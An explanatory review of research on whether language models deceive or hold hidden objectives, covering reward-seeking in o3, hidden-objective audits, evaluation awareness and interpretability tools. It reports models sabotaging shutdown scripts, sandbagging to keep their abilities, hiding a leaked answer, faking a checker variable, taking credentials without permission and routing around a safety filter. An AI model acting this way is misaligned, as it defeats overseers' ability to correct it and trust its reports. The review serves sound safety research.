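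This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the mazes. A linear probe for the map reached only 39.1%, compared with 75.7% for the more flexible probe, so the flexible probe may have computed part of the map itself. Patching activations at the probed positions, in single layers, did not change the model's moves. Because the prompt told the model its goal, the study could show only that the model represents a goal it has been given. The nearest thing to an unintended goal appeared in the model's behaviour. When the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key.

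*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies reward-seeking, a goal that matters more for AI risk. Developers often train language models with a grader, an automated process that scores the models' answers. A model may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, and the two goals lead to the same behavior whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell these goals apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

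They ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said it rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also sided more with the grader on average, although the trend varied by evaluation. Their sensitivity to disagreements between parties other than the grader changed little.

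The ambiguity that complicated the maze work is useful here. Højmark and colleagues set out to change only what the model believes about its grader, so if its behaviour changes, that behaviour must depend on what it believes the grader rewards. But the test measures only behaviour, so it doesn't identify anything inside o3 that represents the grader or show how the model uses it. In other tests, the o3 versions mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to please it in 39–42%, so some of this behaviour may involve no visible reasoning about graders. If researchers could find a representation of the grader in the activations, they could check whether it is active when the model acts to please the grader without mentioning it, and whether removing that representation makes the model keep its promises.

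Højmark and colleagues also can't tell whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Only the second would fit deceptive alignment. To establish it, a researcher would have to find the further objective inside the model and show that the model stops seeking the grader's approval when she suppresses that objective. This is harder than finding an objective planted in a model, because nobody can tell her what to look for.

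## Judging whether a language model is deceiving

When researchers plant an objective in a model, they know what it is and can check whether an auditor finds it. Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), using a version of Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5. They first trained it on text that included invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. (A reward model is an automated scorer that stands in for human raters during training.) The list included harmless biases, such as favoring recipes with chocolate, and harmful ones, such as disfavoring advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

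Four teams who knew nothing about this then investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model questions, and failed. The training data helped a great deal because it contained documents that explicitly describe the biases. If an objective arose naturally, the training data might not contain such documents.

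### Auditing without the training data

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, set an AI auditor the same task without the training data. They gave it a tool made from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the activations from a single position in a text and writes a few short passages about them. The other, the reconstructor, sees only those passages and tries to reproduce the activations. Training rewards the pair for accuracy, measured as

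1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean).

Always guessing the mean would score 0 and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The formula doesn't require the passages to be true, or even readable, so the researchers started both copies off on summaries written by another Claude model.

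To win, the auditor had to show that the model knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models. It won 12–15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). In a typical win, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the tool on the response and found a passage in the tool's output describing this as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that ideally each stand for one concept, were less useful. They revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general.

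The researchers had help that an auditor of an unfamiliar model would lack. Earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias just before the middle of the network, so they applied the tool there. A version trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The verbalizer also began as a copy of the model under audit, so its weights had already been trained on the invented documents. When it names the Oxford paper, the name may come from the activations or from that training. Either would help an auditor, but only the first is evidence about what the model was computing when it wrote the recipe.

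The verbalizer also produces false claims. Given a text about Korean historical records, it may name a source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer's claims about general themes were more often right than its claims about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several positions. However, they could check only claims about the text the model was reading, because there is no transcript of the model's internal reasoning.

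Planted objectives may also be unusually easy to find. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms, each fine-tuned (trained further) on narrow material such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations over the first few words. When they added this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote, the model produced text resembling its fine-tuning data. For example, the cake model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by describing a method for baking cakes. An AI agent given such results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only question the models, and over 30 times better at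 identifying the details. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, though some models then learned their objective less well.

The model that Marks and colleagues built was not among the 33, and the invented documents were only part of its training data, so the training may have left a fainter trace. But the training repeatedly covered a single theme, which natural training might not do, so auditors will probably do worse on natural objectives than on planted ones.

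### Tests that the model recognises

Nobody has a confirmed answer about whether a deployed model is deceiving that a judgment could be checked against. Developers mostly put the model in situations where it could misbehave and see what it does, which works poorly if the model detects that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the company's published report on the model's tests, describes 100 invented scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, for example by giving the model a chance to delete files that incriminate it. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of them, but in over 80% its output included a remark that the scenario looked like a test.

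To see whether the model behaved well because it was aware of being evaluated, Anthropic's researchers steered against that awareness. They made one vector by recording activations on a sentence about an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" and subtracting those for a sentence about an ordinary conversation. Another 13 vectors came from similar pairs and from features for things like fake or suspicious content. Steering against any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often. With some vectors, it still never misbehaved. With most of the others, it misbehaved in 1–5% of scenarios, and the highest rate was 8–9%. Steering with ten random features produced no misbehaviour, so the increase was not just a result of disturbing the network.

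The often-quoted rise "from 0% to 8%" is real, but it was measured with the most effective vectors, and picking the best of 14 results on 100 scenarios tends to exaggerate an effect. The increase also depended on the scenarios. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering led to misbehaviour in one or a few cases, and in a set about financial crime it led to none. Without steering, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 11% of the time in the original scenarios and over 40% of the time in the sabotage ones, so Sonnet 4.5 seems to have improved for reasons besides recognising tests.

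It is also unclear why the steering worked. In one scenario, the steered model deleted the incriminating files without discussing the decision, which is unusual even when models misbehave, and Anthropic suggests that the steering may have made it reason less well. The vectors might also have captured some ethical caution as well as awareness of being tested, although the sentences used to make them do not mention good or bad behaviour. Even if this awareness does restrain the model, it is not necessarily scheming, because recognising a test might remind it of its principles.

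Anthropic's researchers repeated the experiment in 2026 on an early version of a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. For comparison, they also steered with vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as a train arriving at a station and one leaving it. Anthropic reports that steering against awareness moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly by making the model more willing to help people misuse it. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. The steered model still misbehaved less than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, did without steering.

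The researchers also used a verbalizer to estimate how often Mythos Preview recognised a test without saying so. They excluded audit conversations that mentioned testing. In the rest, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness, usually only in the activations, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Of about 2,700 turns of real coding work inside Anthropic, 0.3% showed awareness. Because verbalizers sometimes produce false descriptions, the difference between the two settings is more informative than either figure alone.

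Awareness has apparently grown since then. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely be used to tell tests from real use, though the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. These figures count transcripts in which a judge connected the awareness to a choice the model made, so they are not comparable with the 7.6% of turns for Mythos Preview. cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

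An outside experiment suggests that the change may no longer be modest. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in a scenario where it often cheats, and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The share of runs in which it cheated fell from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The added line may also have reduced cheating by hinting that the user disapproves of it, rather than by signalling that somebody was watching. If the result holds up, good behaviour in a test that Fable 5.2 recognises is little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

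### Looking inside an incident

Anthropic's researchers also examined the activations of early versions of Mythos Preview in cases where they had broken rules. In one case, the model was instructed not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. The model submitted that answer without disclosing the leak. It also widened its margin of error, reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

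The model's written reasoning is enough to establish the cover-up. The activations help show whether the model had gone looking for the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, and features for cheating and privileged information became active only once the answer appeared, so the model probably found the answer by accident.

In another case, the model was told to complete a task without macros. It used them anyway and added a variable called No_macro_used, which was set to true but did nothing. The model wrote nothing about its motive, but the verbalizer described the variable as a trick to mislead an automated checker. One could plausibly infer that from the variable's name alone, and Anthropic did not test whether thoughts of a checker had caused the model to add it.

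Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a causal test of this kind on a toy problem. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's passages, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than under random steering. This test goes further than the reward-seeking study of o3, which could measure only behaviour. However, whether Opus 4.6 chose even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the effect did not reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

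Features with alarming names need the same kind of test. Mythos Preview once searched a running program's memory for login credentials that it had no permission to use, while a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. Strengthening that feature tended to make the model stop and refuse rather than search harder, so the feature apparently serves as a warning as well as a description. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the later Mythos 5 also represents some of its reckless actions as transgressions while it takes them. This means the model had some idea that it was transgressing, but it does not show that the model acted to deceive anyone.

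Internal evidence can also conflict. When a safety filter stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous setting into a script, the model planned to have the user add the setting later. Features for evasion and secrecy were active as it wrote the plan, but the verbalizer's text described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the model registered that it was bypassing a check but did not regard this as wrong. On that reading, the model misjudged what it was allowed to do, which is closer to confusion than to scheming.

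### Scheming or confusion

Researchers have mostly tried to separate the two by changing the instructions. In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 and some other models sabotaged a script that was going to shut them down partway through a series of maths problems. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), added an instruction that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, and the sabotage disappeared. The models had apparently treated the shutdown as an obstacle to completing the task.

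In 2026 researchers applied the same approach to sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. They gave o3 and DeepSeek's R1 an arithmetic test, with documentation saying that the developers would remove knowledge of arithmetic from any model that scored above 50% and would not deploy it. Both models sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. They may have been trying to protect their abilities or their chances of deployment, or they may have read the documentation as a hint that the user wanted a low score.

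The researchers made two changes intended to remove only the hint. The first presented the passage as one the developers had just deleted from the documentation to hide it from models, with a note that the policy still applied. The second removed a confusing line about deployment from the request, lengthened the documentation and marked the passage as meant for developers. Either change stopped both models from sandbagging, and the researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions fully explained the behavior.

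A contributor to *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), an earlier study of o3, objected that confusion did not fit that study's results. The study had varied the stated consequences of a high score. o3 sandbagged when it stood to lose deployment or abilities, but not when the documentation named certain other consequences. A model that was merely confused by the documentation should have sandbagged in those cases too. The researchers replied that the request began by saying the developers wanted to see whether the model could be deployed. This conflicts with the documentation only when a high score prevents deployment, so confusion could still explain the pattern.

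The objector then produced results for requests without that opening line. With many of these requests, o3 still sandbagged when deployment or its abilities were at stake, but it never sandbagged to a statistically significant degree for the other consequences. The researchers agreed that this answered their point. They had already withdrawn the claim that ambiguity fully explained o3's behaviour, but they stood by their conclusion about R1.

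Removing a behaviour therefore doesn't establish its full cause. If a clarification stops the sandbagging, the ambiguity was necessary in that setting, but the model may have needed a motive as well. The objector also suspected that some change to the prompt can make almost any misbehaviour vanish. Varying the consequences is a better test, because a model that wants to avoid them should respond differently from a confused one. This test supports the modest claim that o3 sandbagged at least partly to avoid losing deployment or abilities.

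### Whether anyone needs to look inside

Both sides in this dispute used only the models' behaviour and, where visible, their written reasoning, which supports the view that researchers can get evidence for threat models without interpretability. The same team also used behaviour to uncover an unexpected motive in R1, which seems to have been trying to stay consistent with its earlier self. They showed R1 a note admitting that somebody had tampered with a test to keep AI models out of autonomous weapons. R1 concealed the tampering 46.9% of the time when the note came from an earlier instance of itself, but only 7.4% when it came from a whistleblowing developer.

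Such methods require researchers to rerun a situation many times with small changes, which may not be possible for an incident in real use. They also require that the model not recognise the reruns as tests, which is getting harder to arrange. Asking the model is not a good substitute. Kimi K2 Thinking often cheated at a guessing game by opening the file that contained the answer. When asked about its own conduct, it called this legitimate 80% of the time, but it never did so when researchers had it judge the same transcript as an outside observer.

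Researchers with access to o3's activations could test whether confusion explains its sandbagging. They could look for one representation of the user wanting a low score and another of the model losing its abilities, then suppress each while o3 takes the test. If confusion is the whole explanation, suppressing the representation of losing its abilities should not change the sandbagging. Nobody has published this experiment, and the suppression would need the same controls as Anthropic's steering.

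Explaining a known incident is easier than certifying that a model is not deceptive. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda argued that neither interpretability nor any other current method is likely to rule out deception with high confidence. He still considered interpretability worth having as one safeguard among several, and as a way to gather evidence about why a model did something suspicious.

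The audit results support his view. If a method finds hidden objectives only 15% of the time, about as often as the auditor with the verbalizer did, finding nothing would lower the probability that a model has one from, say, 20% to 17.5% at best. But a single confirmed finding would show that the model has a hidden objective.

Developers still have to reach an overall judgement. By September 2026 Anthropic had raised its assessment of the risk that misalignment causes catastrophic harm, from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the assessment at "low".
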